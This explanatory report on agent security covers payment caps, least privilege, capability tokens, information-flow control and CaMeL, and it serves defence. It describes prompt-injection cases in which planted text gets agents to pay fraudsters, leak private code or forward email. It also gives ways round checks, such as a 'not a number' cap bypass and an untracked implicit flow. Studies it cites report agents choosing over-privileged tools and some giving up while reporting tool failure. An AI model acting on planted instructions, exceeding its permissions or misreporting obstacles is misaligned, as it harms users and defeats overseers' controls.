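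The group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than the group that approved every action. Members of the standing-rules group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came to them as prompts. They approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in their group. A standing rule is a passive barrier only if it determines in advance whether an action goes ahead, and an "ask" rule leaves that decision to a person at the time.

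Companies can reserve human approval for the decisions that most need it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether they could be reversed. It blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) includes the option of asking a person to decide on a whole plan at once. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. This suggests that people read plans more closely, although they may have rejected many for poor quality rather than safety.

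The company could let the invoice agent pay familiar accounts without approval, up to the daily cap, and require approval only for new payees and changes of bank details. A clerk would phone the supplier before each approval. These requests should be rare enough for the clerk to check each one properly, and they cover the two frauds on the left of the bow-tie.

### The most the invoice agent can lose

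Suppose the bank caps the agent's total payments at $15,000 a day, and a clerk checks the bank statement often enough to find any wrong payment and cancel the agent's key within two days.

**Maximum loss = daily cap × days until someone stops the agent = $15,000 × 2 = $30,000**

With these barriers, the most the company could lose in one episode is $30,000, and the usual loss would probably be smaller. Without them, the agent could pay out the whole $400,000 balance. These maximums can be calculated without estimating how often fraudsters will write to the agent or how easily they will deceive it.

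The limit holds only if the bank, or software that the agent cannot change, enforces the cap. If the cap is only an instruction in the agent's prompt, a message that gets the agent to pay a fraudster may also get it to ignore the cap, and the possible loss is again $400,000. The cap must also cover any other key the agent can use to reach the account.

A cap without detection only delays the loss. At $15,000 a day, the agent could empty the account on the 27th day, before its 90-day key expires. The company still depends on the clerk, but the clerk has two days to find the problem instead of a few seconds to answer a prompt.

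The loss estimate depends on how the cap defines a day. If the cap resets at midnight, an agent that starts at 11 p.m. on Monday and stops 48 hours later can spend three days' allowance, or $45,000. A cap on spending in any 24-hour period would prevent this. Similarly, if fraud starts on Friday evening and nobody looks at the statement until Monday, the agent may have spent four days' allowance, or $60,000.

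The cap also delays some legitimate payments. On a day when the company owes $20,000, the agent can pay only $15,000, and the rest has to wait or a person has to pay it. A lower cap would reduce the possible loss but delay more payments. If the clerk could find and stop the problem within one day, the maximum loss would fall to $15,000 without delaying any more payments. Neither the cap nor faster detection limits other kinds of harm, such as a leak of suppliers' bank details.

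### When barriers fail together

A company may add a second barrier in case the first one fails. Suppose the invoice agent has two programs that check each invoice for fraud, and each misses 1 false invoice in 100. If their failures are independent, meaning that one program missing an invoice doesn't change the chance that the other misses it, both will miss 1 false invoice in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100).

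But both programs may rely on the supplier files. If a fraudster has tricked an employee into changing a supplier's bank details in those files, neither program will find anything wrong. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, gives a definition from Smith and Watson that excludes cascades, in which one part's failure makes the next part fail. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, reports that when it assesses safety problems at nuclear plants, a greater chance of common-cause failure often contributes substantially to the risk.

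The beta-factor model is the simplest way to include shared causes. It divides each barrier's failures into those with a shared cause, which defeat both barriers at once, and independent failures.

**Chance that both fail = βq + ((1 − β)q)<sup>2</sup>**

Here *q* is the chance that one barrier fails, and β (beta) is the fraction of its failures that have a shared cause. If *q* is 1 in 100 and β is one tenth, the calculation is:

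- Shared cause: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001
- Two independent failures: (0.9 × 0.01)<sup>2</sup> = 0.000081
- Total: 0.001081, or about 1 in 900

The barriers therefore fail together almost eleven times as often as in the first calculation, although nine tenths of each barrier's failures are independent. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* leaves out the second term, which gives 1 in 1,000. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* has an example with two computer disks, one of which can take over if the other fails. The chance of losing both within a year is 0.0016, but ignoring the shared cause would give 0.0003.

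A third barrier with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared cause would still defeat all three 1 time in 1,000, however rarely their independent failures coincided. Halving β to one twentieth would help more, reducing the chance that the original two both fail to about 1 in 1,700.

The model assumes that both barriers fail equally often, that a shared cause always defeats both, and that their other failures are unrelated. Engineers can estimate β from records of equipment failures, but companies have few records of agent failures, so the value of one tenth used here is only an illustration. The result is most useful for comparing designs.

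Anthropic's study of testers provides rare evidence on whether two barriers for agents fail independently. Its classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only 6 of those 116 (5%), compared with 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked. The two barriers therefore tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because some commands look harmless to both people and models. Requiring both to approve each command would have reduced the number missed only from 116 to 110.

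Attackers make the problem worse. Touzet and colleagues point out that an attacker can use what they learn from 100 failed attempts to plan the next one, so an analyst who treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the risk. Even without learning, a fraudster who sends 100 false invoices has about a 10% chance of getting at least one past two barriers that fail together 1 time in 900. If the barriers were independent, the chance would be about 1%.

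To make barriers more independent, the analyst can look for anything that appears twice in the last column of the bow-tie. The same trick may fool a second AI model that reads the same email as the first, and a clerk who reads only the agent's summary may repeat the agent's mistake. A phone call to the supplier is a better second check, but the clerk should take the number from an old contract, because a fraudster who changed the bank details in the supplier files may have changed the phone number too. The bank's cap doesn't rely on any of these records, so it would still limit the day's loss to $15,000 if every check on the invoice failed.

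## Limiting permissions to the task and to each delegate

A cap on payments limits one permission, but most agents hold many, and few tasks need them all. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a programmer who connects an agent to GitHub with one of the site's older, broad access tokens. The agent can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository (a project's stored files) the programmer can open. It needs just two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository.

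People and ordinary programs also have more access than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's analysis, which found that cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study which found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub jobs had too much access. Excess access is more dangerous when an agent has it, because of prompt injection.

### Five levels of least privilege

A developer can narrow the GitHub agent's access at five levels. The limits in the last column are illustrations.

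| Level | Question | Limit for an agent that summarises issues |
|---|---|---|
| Tool menu | Which tools does the harness offer the model? | The two tools for reading issues |
| Call | May the agent use this tool now? | Yes, until the summary is finished |
| Arguments | On which resource, and with which values? | Only the repository the user named |
| Returned data | How much of the result enters the prompt? | The text of each issue, without email addresses |
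| Delegation | What does a sub-agent receive? | Read access to ten issues for five minutes |

Limiting an agent to a few tools is easy, but each tool may still work on every repository unless the system also checks the arguments passed to it. Limits on returned data matter too, because a permitted read can return more data than the task needs, and whatever enters the prompt stays available to the agent for the rest of the session.

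A program that checks calls one at a time can miss what they add up to. Surapani, Dolabehera Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and found two main gaps, in enforcement while an agent is running and in limits on what it can accumulate over many calls.

### Predicting what a task needs

Companies usually grant access by role, so an accountant can open everything that accountants sometimes need. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) argues that companies settled for this because nobody could work out separate permissions for every task a person does. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can read it and predict which permissions the task needs.

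Noyan tested this on 600 tasks at an invented company with six departments. Each task has a label listing the minimum it needs out of 15 permissions. The system grants a permission only if three parts agree:

- a fixed ceiling for the department
- a classifier, built on a small language model, that predicts the task's permissions from its description
- rules against dangerous pairs, such as reading a database and sending web requests, with exceptions for departments whose work needs both

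Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk, so an agent with all 15 permissions scores 31 points. The table shows how many of those points each arrangement removed, on average, over 100 test tasks.

| Arrangement | Share of the 31 points removed |
|---|---|
| Department ceiling alone | 27.9% |
| Classifier alone | 84.2% |
| Ceiling and classifier | 84.4% |
| Ceiling, classifier and rules | 84.4% |

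These figures mean little without the error rates, because a system that refused every permission would remove 100%. At its standard setting, the classifier granted an unnecessary permission in 23% of tasks and withheld a necessary one in 21%. An agent that lacks a necessary permission has to ask a person or fail. Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for letting the system block real work: fewer than 10% of tasks could lose a necessary permission, and at least 90% of the permissions granted had to be necessary. No setting of the classifier met both. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, withheld a necessary permission in only 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%.

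The unnecessary grants were mostly small. The full system left an agent with 4.85 points on average, of which only about half a point was unnecessary. A quarter of the unnecessary grants were for permission to read the database, which covers both harmless and confidential tables. Noyan suggests splitting this permission by how sensitive the data is, so that the limit would apply to the tool's arguments instead of the whole tool.

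The rules against dangerous pairs of permissions added nothing while the classifier was working. To see what they would do if an attacker bypassed it, Noyan applied them to the department ceilings alone. They removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the points in three departments, but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. The data department was the worst case because all its agents had permission to read uploaded files, so the rules took away their web access even when the task involved no upload. Noyan expects that a rule applied only when an agent tried to use both permissions would avoid nearly all of these false denials, but has not tested one.

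The main weakness is that the classifier trusts the task description. If an attacker can add a sentence to the description, the classifier may grant whatever permissions that sentence calls for. The department ceilings can also be wrong. In earlier work on the same invented company, described in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan had to revise the policy and the tasks together to cut the number of tasks that broke a ceiling from 46 to 3. A real company would find such mistakes when its agents stopped working.

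Other systems set permissions for each task. MiniScope derives a hierarchy of permissions and enforces the part that a task needs. Progent uses a language model to write rules about which tools an agent may call and with which arguments. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, ran Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. When there was no attack, agents using GPT-4o completed 68% of the tasks with Progent and about 81% without it. The rules often allowed only the argument values that the model had predicted from the request. If a user asks an agent to pay an attached bill, for example, the amount is unknown until the agent opens the bill. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao were comparing Progent with their own system, but the problem would affect any method that fixes the arguments before the work begins.

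A task can also change partway through. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine that the user who wanted a comment on GitLab issue 745 then asks for a summary of the issue. By then the prompt may contain text from strangers, which could influence any model asked to predict the new permissions. Clearing the prompt first would be safe, but the agent would lose the information it had gathered.

### Permissions that stretch and return

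Parkinson and colleagues propose a design they call elastic least privilege, for tasks whose needs nobody can predict. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can ask for more, up to a limit set by its owner. Some combinations are always forbidden, including having all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. Each extra permission expires, and holding it uses up a budget that slowly refills.

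**Cost per minute = multiplier × total power of the extra permissions**

In the example, reading has a power of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The multiplier rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination of three properties. It is 1.5 when the session has one of them and 3 when it has two, and the system refuses the third. Repeated requests cost more.

Suppose the agent has read public issues, which strangers can write, and now has to repair a public project. Read access to the code has a power of 1 and a multiplier of 1.5, so it uses 1.5 units a minute. Adding write access raises the power to 4 and the multiplier to 3, which brings the rate to 12 units a minute. An agent that reads first, asks for write access only when it has found the fault, and gives up both permissions afterwards uses 93 units, including a small addition for the second request. If it asked for both at the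 start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would use 240.

In a second example, a planted instruction makes the agent collect private code and publish it. The agent gains access to eight private repositories before its remaining budget is too small for a ninth, and it loses access to all eight when the budget runs out. The system blocks it from publishing anything because the session already combines strangers' text with private data. This restriction lasts for the whole session, even after the agent gives up its access to the private code. It would also stop an honest agent from moving private code to a public project when the owner wanted that.

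With a full budget of 600 units and a refill of 5 a minute, an agent can spend at most 900 units in any hour without further approval. At the triple rate, that is enough for access to five private repositories for the whole hour. This limit holds whatever the model does, as long as all access to the repositories goes through the system. But a leak takes seconds, so Parkinson and colleagues advise forbidding any access whose misuse would be irreversible, or requiring approval for each use. An attacker could also stop the agent's legitimate work by making it waste its budget. The examples come from a simulation with invented prices, and nobody has yet built the system.

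### Agents that choose the stronger tool

Elastic least privilege shows the agent the downside of each choice, in the hope that it will choose the weaker tool when that is enough, but agents often don't. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six could do the job. To change an employee's manager, for instance, an agent could submit the usual personnel form or write directly to the database and bypass its checks. The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error.

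In more than 30% of their tasks, six of the models used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) repeats the test on eight models and adds a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". It also tests an instruction to use the least powerful tool and retry after an error. The pattern is clearest in the results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large model.

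| What the agent received | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels alone halved early use of the powerful tools but hardly changed how often the agent eventually used them. The agent tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors, and then used the database, although a second attempt at any ordinary tool would have worked. Labels that gave each tool's response time instead of its power did not reduce early use in any model, so the extra text alone did not cause the reduction.

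Caution also left many tasks unfinished. Without labels or instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool in only 7.9% of tasks but finished just 19.9%. It usually stopped after the errors and reported that the tools had failed. The instruction raised its completion rate to 32.0%, mainly by getting it to retry.

In these tasks, a developer could have prevented every misuse, with no downside, by removing the powerful tools. But real developers rarely know in advance that the ordinary tools will be enough. Labels and instructions are useful for the powerful tools that have to stay, but they don't change the agent's authority.

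### The confused deputy

Even well-chosen permissions can cause harm if an agent uses them for the wrong person. The programmer Norm Hardy described the classic case in 1988. A company let its compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, write to a system folder so that it could record usage statistics. The same folder held the company's billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and when one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

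Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted with authority from both the company and the user, and could not indicate to the operating system whose authority it was using for each file. An agent is in the same position when it holds a company's credentials and takes requests from many people.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, provide notation that makes the condition exact. Let *R* be the set of permissions, in which the pair (*x*, *r*) means that *x* may access resource *r*. If *u* is the user who makes a request and *a* is the agent, a confused deputy is possible when:

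**(*a*, *r*) ∈ *R* and (*u*, *r*) ∉ *R***

The condition holds when the agent may access a resource *r* that the requesting user may not. This is sometimes intentional. For example, a payroll agent might read every salary to give a manager the average, which the manager is allowed to know, without revealing individual salaries. The condition therefore identifies where misuse is possible, and the analyst still has to check whether the user can influence what the agent does with *r*.

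In a prompt injection, the real requester is the person who wrote the planted text. The user may have every right to the files, so a check of the user's rights would pass. The analyst has to treat the attacker as *u*, which is difficult because the harness may be unable to trace a tool call to the person whose words led to it.

Agents that serve a group face this problem constantly. *The Agent Access Model*, which Silverlock wrote for the internet company Cloudflare, describes an agent that works for both Alice and Bob, though only Alice may see revenue figures. The agent summarises a discussion using those figures, and then Bob asks about it. A full answer would leak Alice's data, but limiting the agent to what both can see would make it much less useful to Alice. Silverlock knows of no widely used system that solves this end to end, and suggests separate sessions for each person in the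 meantime.

### How capability tokens help

Capability tokens keep a program from confusing the name of a file with permission to change it. With tokens, Hardy's compiler would work like this:

1. The user creates an output file and receives a token to write to it.
2. The user passes that token to the compiler along with the source code.
3. The compiler writes the debugging output with the user's token, and the statistics with its own.
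4. A user who wants to overwrite the billing file has no token for it to pass on, and its name alone gives the compiler no right to write there.

An agent can also limit permissions when it delegates. Before passing a token to a sub-agent, it restricts the token, for example by removing write access or setting an earlier expiry time. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, traces this idea to macaroons, which are credentials that let a holder add restrictions but let nobody remove them. In Tallam's design, an agent has only the rights that are present and unexpired at every link in the delegation chain.

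Suppose a hotel manager asks a planning agent for a report on guests' complaints, and the planning agent has a sub-agent read them.

| Link | Rights it could use by itself | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Read bookings, read complaints, edit complaints, send email | 17:00 |
| Planning agent | Read bookings, read complaints, send email | 10:30 |
| Reading agent | Read complaints, read staff files | 10:10 |

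Only "read complaints" appears in all three rows, so that is all the reading agent can do for this task, and only until 10:10. Its right to read staff files has no effect, because neither the manager nor the planning agent has that right. Without the intersection, the reading agent would meet the condition for a confused deputy, because it could open staff files for a manager who isn't allowed to read them.

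If an administrator cancels the planning agent's token at 10:05, the reading agent should lose its access too. This works only if the service that holds the complaints checks every link in the delegation chain at each request. A service that checks only the last token, or reuses an earlier approval, would keep answering until 10:10. Short expiry times limit the damage from a missed cancellation, but a task that runs longer than expected will need new tokens.

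A thief could still use a copied token until it expires, unless developers bind the token to a secret key, as AP2 does with its mandates, and keep that key from the model. Tokens also don't remove the lethal trifecta here, because the planning agent can still read private bookings, read whatever guests write, and send email.

### What audits of agent frameworks found

Many developers build agents with frameworks, which are ready-made software for running the loop between model and tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the agent toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent can call, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy before running it. Stripe's toolkit, for example, can limit an agent to certain operations, but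 passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplies.

To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prepared tool call that changed a mock shop's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran it because the tool was on the list of available tools and the account number had the right format. Mellafe Zuvic does not call this a vulnerability, since the frameworks leave such checks to the developers who use them. But a developer who assumes that a short list of tools is enough protection would leave the payout account open to this kind of change.

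Mellafe Zuvic then added a program called ScopeGate, which refused the same call. ScopeGate compares the tool and its arguments with lists written by the operator, checks that any amount is below a cap, and requires a unique key so that the same payment can't run twice. It refuses any call that fails these checks or causes an error. An early version blocked amounts greater than the cap, but an attacker could get past this check by entering "not a number", a special value that is never greater than anything. After this was fixed, ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls from an AI attacker that could read the reasons for each refusal. It also allowed all ten legitimate test calls, but ten is too few to estimate how often it would block real work.

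In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) asked what would happen if an attacker fully controlled an agent's model. They set eight requirements, including narrowing rights at every handover, short-lived credentials, prompt revocation, and enforcement outside the model. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of them by default. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, did better because its rules provide for short-lived tokens and tie each one to a single server. However, they do not narrow the rights an agent passes on when it delegates to another.

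The evidence behind these verdicts varies. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, but inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read the specification of MCP. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product that fills this gap. However, Mellafe Zuvic independently reached the same conclusion about LangGraph.

They also built a program that issues and checks attenuated tokens. In 2,000 simulated cases, a sub-agent under an attacker's control could perform an average of 1.5 actions, compared with 8,100 when it inherited the main agent's credential. The set-up determined the size of this difference, since 1.5 was the average size of the sub-agent's assigned task and 8,100 covered everything in the simulated company. The more useful result is that the 1.5 would stay the same if the company grew. One attack succeeded, as they expected, because an attacker who could impersonate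 the sub-agent's machine could use its token.

Neither audit measured how many companies add their own checks. Developers who use cheaper models have more reason to add them. Mellafe Zuvic reports that in simulated attacks, 12 low-cost models attempted an unauthorised action 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models.

### What AgentCap adds

AgentCap, the system that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built, issues a new token for each approved action. To make a payment, an agent proposes the call and states its purpose. A policy engine outside the model checks the request and, if it passes, signs a token. A separate gateway checks the token before forwarding the call. Under the sample banking policy, a payment token works once and expires after 30 seconds, and the agent must have permission to check the balance first.

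AgentCap also checks where important arguments came from. Suppose someone plants a note in a list of transactions with instructions to pay a stranger. Paying is part of the agent's job, so a token limited to payments would still allow the payment. AgentCap blocks it because the stranger's name appears only in untrusted text, not in the user's request. The idea comes from systems such as CaMeL that control how untrusted data can flow.

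Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another collection of prompt injection attacks.

| Model and test | Successful attacks without AgentCap | Successful attacks with AgentCap | Fall in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| GPT-5.4, AgentDojo | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| GPT-4o, InjecAgent | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
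| GPT-5.4, InjecAgent | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Some of the remaining attacks only made the agent write something false, which no check on tools can stop. Others used an argument or data field that the policy had not marked as needing protection, so the policies are as important as the program. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies by hand after reading the tests' tools and user tasks, and finalized them before the tests. They did not write them to match particular attacks. A company whose users make less predictable requests should expect more false denials. Each result comes from a single run.

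AgentCap includes a tool that checks a policy for mistakes before anyone uses it. In a sample policy for customer service, the tool found that no agent could delete a customer's record, because one rule required a permission that another rule forbade. AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent and, by default, withdraws all of an agent's permissions after three refused or suspicious actions in a row. This stops an attacker from probing for gaps, but an honest agent that keeps making the same mistake would also lose its access.

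When an agent delegates a token, AgentCap lets it reduce the token's number of uses, lifetime and number of further handovers. The action and the resource have to stay the same. An agent with a token for a whole folder can't narrow it to one file for a sub-agent, so policy writers have to define small resources from the start.

### A fixed boundary or a judge for each action

Cloudflare and Google both want to check every action an agent takes, but they differ on how much to decide beforehand. In Cloudflare's Agent Access Model, a person approves a template for each kind of task. When a task starts, the system gives the agent only the access that the template, the user's own rights and the company's policy all allow. That access can't expand during the task, and it shrinks when the agent reads protected data.

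Silverlock gives the example of an agent that compares a payment processor's nightly report with two ledgers and posts a summary for the finance team. The agent is also allowed to open support cases with the processor. When the report arrives, the system closes the agent's connections to the processor and its support desk before passing the report to the model. In one ledger, the agent then reads a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The harness blocks this, and the network would also block a direct connection. The agent can still post its summary, but only as a status and a few totals, with no free text that could carry stolen data.

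Google's *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) relies more on judgement at the time of the action. It describes fixed rules as a "floor", with an AI reasoning engine above them. The engine considers who is asking, what they are working on, how sensitive the data is, and what they did before and afterwards. It can allow the action, deny it, or issue a challenge, such as asking the user to explain the request or touch a security key.

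In their example, an agent called SalesGenie is allowed to read sales reports but tries to open a confidential strategy document. The older access check lets it through. The engine detects that the user handles only financial clients in one region and has no assignment that requires the document. The user must then confirm the request and get approval from the team that owns the data. If the user fails these checks and a slower investigation finds signs of theft, the system cuts off access.

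Under Cloudflare's model, SalesGenie's request would fail at once, because a template for reading sales reports would not include the strategy document. Nobody would have to judge the user's intentions. But if the user needed the document, someone would have to authorise a new task, whereas Google's engine could approve an unusual request within minutes. Google's approach therefore suits work that is hard to describe in advance. However, its reasoning engine can be wrong, and its slower investigations may finish after the data has leaked.

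Silverlock points out that the two designs can work together, because a smaller set of possible actions leaves the engine fewer to judge. Neither company has published results that allow a comparison. *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) says that Google's early internal versions detect misuse of access better, but gives no figures. According to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, Google's platform for business agents already offers customers a related engine, which compares each proposed tool call with the user's intent and with rules in plain language.

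### Agents that operate a browser or a screen

All these methods need actions that a rule can name, such as "read this issue" or "pay this supplier". An agent that operates a screen produces clicks and keystrokes instead. A click at a certain point might post a comment on one page and delete a project on another, so a rule about clicks couldn't separate the two, and forbidding all clicks would make the agent useless.

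Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a partial solution for browsers. Whatever the agent clicks, the browser has to send the website an HTTP request. Posting a comment and deleting a project produce different requests, so ceLLMate applies its rules to the requests. A rule could allow the request that adds a comment to issue 745 and block everything else the agent sends to GitLab.

To write such a rule, someone has to know what each request does, and ceLLMate depends on website developers to supply that information. Working out the right rules from a user's instructions is an open research problem. Web traffic is encrypted, so a control on the company's network may detect only which site the agent is contacting, unless the company decrypts the traffic at a point it trusts. A program that edits files on the user's computer may not send any web requests.

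Until websites describe their requests in a form that such rules can use, a company can give the agent its own account on each site, with as few rights as the site allows. If the account has no right to delete, the site blocks a deletion however the agent attempts it. But many sites offer only one kind of account, and on those the agent can do whatever a logged-in person can.

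## Restricting where private and untrusted data can flow

An agent with only the permissions its task needs can still do what an attacker wants. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about Project X and send the summary to the user's manager. The agent needs one tool to read the mailbox and another to send email. If one of the emails contains an instruction to send the top email in the mailbox to an attacker, the agent can follow it using the same two tools with different arguments.

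A check on the tool alone would allow both emails, and nobody can write a fixed list of recipients for an assistant that has to answer new people every day. But the user named only one of the recipients, and a stranger named the other. AgentCap therefore checks the source of important arguments. *Information-flow control* applies such checks to all the data an agent handles, labelling data by source and secrecy and enforcing rules on where it may go. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics in 1976.

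### Labels and how they combine

An *integrity* label records whether data is trusted, based on who could have written it. A *secrecy* label records who may read the data. For example, the user's own request is normally trusted, while a public web page is untrusted but not secret.

When a program or model makes new data from old, the new data takes the stricter label of each kind:

**label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*)**

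Here *z* is anything derived from *x* and *y*, and ⊔ ("join") gives the least strict label that is at least as strict as both of their labels.

| What the agent combines | Label of the result |
|---|---|
| Trusted and untrusted data | Untrusted |
| Public and secret data | Secret |
| A file that Ana, Ben and Carl may read, and one that Ben, Carl and Dina may read | Only Ben and Carl may read it |
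| A file that Ana, Ben and Carl could have written, and one that Ben, Carl and Dina could have written | Any of the four could have influenced it |

The rule is deliberately cautious because nobody can reliably trace which parts of a prompt affected the output. A summary of ten emails counts as untrusted if any of the emails is untrusted, even one the model ignored.

Before each tool call, a program outside the model checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues consider two policies fundamental. Under the first, the agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if trusted data alone led to the call and its arguments. Under the second, the agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it. The second policy would not stop an attacker from making the agent send a message, but it would keep the message from revealing secrets to anyone who wasn't already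 allowed to read them. With both policies in force, an agent can have all three parts of the lethal trifecta in one session with much less risk of a leak.

### One email request through CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, which combines these labels with the two-model design Willison proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). In Willison's design, one model plans the work and never reads untrusted data, while the other reads untrusted data but has no tools. In CaMeL, the planning model writes a complete program from the user's request, and an interpreter runs it while tracking the source of every value.

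Suppose the user asks for a summary of the Project X emails and wants it sent to Dana, the manager. The program might look like this:

```
emails = search_emails("Project X")
summary = ask_reader("Summarise the progress", emails)
send_email(to="Dana", body=summary)
```

1. The planning model writes these lines from the request and the descriptions of the tools. It has not seen any of the emails.
2. The interpreter runs the first line and stores the messages under the name `emails`. It labels them untrusted and records who may read each one.
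3. The reading model produces the summary. It may obey a planted instruction, but all it can do is return text. The summary takes the combined label of all the emails.
4. Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks the policy. The recipient is trusted because the name came from the user. The summary may go to Dana only if Dana may read every email behind it.
5. If the check passes, the interpreter sends the email. If not, it can block the call or ask the user to confirm it, as TechSpot explains.

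The planted instruction cannot cause a second email because the program contains only one command to send, but it can still corrupt the summary. If the user had asked the agent to reply to the address given in the latest email, the recipient would have come from untrusted text, and a policy that requires a trusted recipient would have blocked the call.

### What CaMeL guarantees and what it costs

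*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the main guarantee control-flow integrity, which means that the agent can make only the tool calls in a program that the planning model wrote from trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which of the program's branches runs, but cannot add a new branch. The policies then restrict which data can go into each call.

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reprints 2025 results for CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of 949 attacks succeeded when CaMeL used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one succeeded when it used o4-mini. The share of tasks completed varied much more. With o4-mini, CaMeL completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of the tasks in each of the four groups. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it completed about half the tasks in three groups and 1.4% of the travel tasks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and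 colleagues, 2026) puts the loss from defences of this kind at up to 30% of completed tasks.

Later work separates the drawbacks of the fixed program from those of the policies. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with newer models, trying each task three times without an attack, and compared it with their own agent, Randori.

| System | Tasks completed with GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed with MiMo-v2.5 |
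|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policy checks | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Randori with policy checks | 75.0% | 64.6% |

Sixteen tasks are too few to rank Randori against a version of CaMeL without policy checks, but CaMeL clearly performs much worse with the checks on. Randori avoids much of this loss through *endorsement*, which means treating particular pieces of untrusted data as trusted. Its planning model decides what to endorse before it sees any outside data. Randori also tests each program in a simulated bank, so it can correct errors without reading real, possibly hostile replies.

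Garby and colleagues also sorted the 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool call or file that the user's task would never involve, so a fixed program would normally defeat it without any labels. Only the other 47 combinations tested the policies themselves.

Stronger models lose less performance from writing the program in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL, with no policies set, on a collection of industrial maintenance tasks. It lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in their adaptation of AgentDojo, and attacks on Fable 5 succeeded 1.5% of the time. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's score as proof of immunity, because attackers who adapt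 their methods have beaten every frontier model in a large public competition. CaMeL's guarantee is therefore a stronger reason to use it with such models than the results of this test.

### Gaps in the tracking

The guarantee covers only the data flows that the interpreter tracks, and Garby and colleagues found some that CaMeL's interpreter misses. Suppose an account balance is secret. A program sets a public variable, `rich`, to true, and changes it to false only if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the line that changes `rich` never runs, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret. The program can then send an outsider an email if `rich` is true, and the email reveals that the balance is high.

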